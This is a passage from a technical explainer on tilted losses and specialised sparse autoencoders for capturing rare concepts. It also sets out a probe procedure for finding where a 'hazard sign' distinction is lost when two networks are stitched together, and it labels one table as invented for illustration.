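The weights depend only on the size of the loss, so a mislabelled image or a corrupted activation gets the same boost as a hazard sign with the same loss. Li and colleagues address this by tilting twice, with a negative tilt within each group to reduce the influence of outliers and a positive tilt between groups to protect small groups. They tested this on a two-class biological dataset with one rare example for every 20 common ones and 30% of the labels reshuffled. Accuracy rose from 24.0% to 77.8% on the rare class and from 83.1% to 90.0% overall. Their method needs group labels again.

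They also applied the tilt to principal component analysis, a linear map that compresses data by keeping a few directions, much like the rank-limited map that dropped the hazard sign. On records of borrowers with high and low education, a tilt of 200 between the two groups made their reconstruction losses almost equal, while a tilt of 10 narrowed the gap less. This is the closest test to the least-squares example, although principal component analysis maps data back to itself instead of from one network to another.

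Training in small batches weakens the method. With one example in a batch, the formula reduces to $\ell$, and *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) notes that the benefits disappear when examples arrive one at a time. If hazard signs are one in 1,000 examples and batches of 64 are drawn at random, only about 6% of batches contain one. Even a very large tilt, applied within each batch, can therefore give the signs only about 6% of the total weight. That is 60 times their ordinary share, but a similar increase would still leave a negligible share for a concept that appears once in a million examples. In that case, the method needs more examples of the concept.

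### Specialised sparse autoencoders

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, combine the tilted loss with a search for such examples. They start with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text and a small seed set of texts about the subject of interest. A retrieval program finds similar texts in a large collection, and the autoencoder continues training on those texts. For physics, the program retrieved 13.9 million tokens using a seed of 9,200. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by shared words, especially on physics text in a different format.

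A concept that is rare in general text is more common in the retrieved text, so the autoencoder is more likely to learn a feature for it. The specialised autoencoder had features for a clearly higher share of rare physics words than one that continued training on general text. A word counted as having a feature if at least one feature strongly promoted it as the next word, which is only a rough sign that the feature represents the concept.

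Muhamed and colleagues' best-known result comes from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman. They looked for autoencoder features that responded to gender, switched them off, and measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled worst. They ran the experiment with 32,768 features per autoencoder and again with 4,096.

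| Features kept | Classifier retrained afterwards? | General autoencoder | Specialised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | No | 76.0 | 88.5 |
| 32,768 | Yes | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| 4,096 | No | 48.6 | 78.8 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 57.1 | 88.5 |

The original classifier scored 24.4% on its worst group. Specialisation therefore gained 12.5 points with the full dictionary, but only 0.5 once the classifier was retrained. Its benefit is clearer with the small dictionary, which lacked many features. The seed set contained only five biographies, but the researchers also used balanced data labelled by gender and profession to decide which features to switch off, and how many.

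This gain came from autoencoders trained with the ordinary loss. In a small test with 64 features and a very large tilt, the tilted loss lowered the largest reconstruction error and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. Features became active on more inputs, so they caught more rare cases but were less precise. Muhamed and colleagues recommend the ordinary loss for fine control over a model and the tilted loss for detecting concepts.

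The loss of precision matters most for the rarest concepts. If a concept appears in one text in 1,000 and its feature is wrongly active on 2% of the others, there are about 20 false positives for every true case. Muhamed and colleagues found that a language model could predict more accurately from a written description when a tilted feature would be active. But half of the examples in that test activated the feature, so the test does not measure precision at natural frequencies.

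*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports training on narrower data. Its autoencoders, trained only on medical text, learned features that were more specific and easier to interpret than those of general autoencoders with the same capacity. Both papers rely on someone choosing the subject in advance.

### Locating the loss of a named category

Whichever method trains the map, someone still has to check the result. If the category has a name, probes can show where the distinction disappeared. Suppose a team has 500 photographs of hazard signs and 500 of ordinary signs that it did not use to fit the map. It can proceed as follows:

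1. Run every photograph through the sender, through the sender and the map, and through the receiver's own first layers. This gives three sets of activations.
2. Train a separate probe on each set to tell hazard signs from ordinary ones, and score it on photographs held back from its training. Guessing scores 50%.
3. Give the frozen policy its own activations and then the mapped ones, and count how often the car brakes.

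The numbers in this table are invented to show the patterns. The policy brakes for about 4% of ordinary signs in every row.

| What happened | Probe on sender | Probe on mapped activations | Probe on receiver's own | Original policy brakes for hazard signs | Joined network brakes for hazard signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The distinction survived | 98% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| The sender lacked it | 52% | 51% | 98% | 95% | 5% |
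| The map erased it | 98% | 52% | 98% | 95% | 4% |
| The map attenuated it | 98% | 96% | 98% | 95% | 4% |
| The policy never reacted to it | 98% | 97% | 97% | 4% | 4% |

The braking rate of the joined network is about the same in the last four rows, but each calls for a different repair. If the sender lacked the distinction, the team needs an earlier layer or another sender. If the map erased it, a wider map or a balanced refit may restore it. If the map attenuated it, the information is still there, so a weaker penalty may be enough. In the last row the problem is in the policy, and only training it on labels that separate the two kinds of sign could make it brake.

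Real results will be less clear. A map might lose half the hazard signs, or the sender and the map might each lose some. The third probe also can't be run if the cameras have changed.

A probe with a strong penalty on its weights may ignore a faint difference for the same reason the ridge map did, making a weakened distinction look erased. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before training the probe reduces this risk. Even if a linear probe has 50% accuracy, a more complex probe might still recover the distinction.

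A high score may come from a cue other than the category itself. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a horse probe that relies on pasture, and recommends testing on hard cases such as horses on beaches. A test for hazard signs should include signs without traffic cones and cones without signs.

A probe trained on the receiver's own activations can also help if the team applies it to the mapped activations without retraining. If its scores for the two kinds of sign still differ in the right direction but by less, the map has shrunk the difference. If its scores no longer differ but a new probe trained on the mapped activations can tell the two kinds apart, the map has probably moved the difference to a direction the policy does not use.

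*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a linear classifier on the original activations with combinations of sparse autoencoder features. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs, the classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) of about 0.998. The best feature combinations reached 0.897 and 0.752 for two autoencoder designs. The classifier used more label information and was scored on its training data, so part of the gap may not come from the autoencoder.

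### Categories nobody thought to name

This check covers only categories that someone thought to name. A team that tests only hazard signs will not notice if the map merges cyclists with parked motorcycles. The team can extend the check with inputs unlike the training data and with causal interventions, which change one part of a network's activations and measure the effect on its output.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding such unnamed concepts, though rare ones often have no feature. To compare two networks, researchers use crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that the shared objective almost never produces a feature that belongs to only one network, so it reserves some features for each network and shares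 the rest. A feature reserved for the sender would be a good candidate for a distinction that the receiver lacks, which one could then test with the probes. But a very rare category may have no feature in a crosscoder either.
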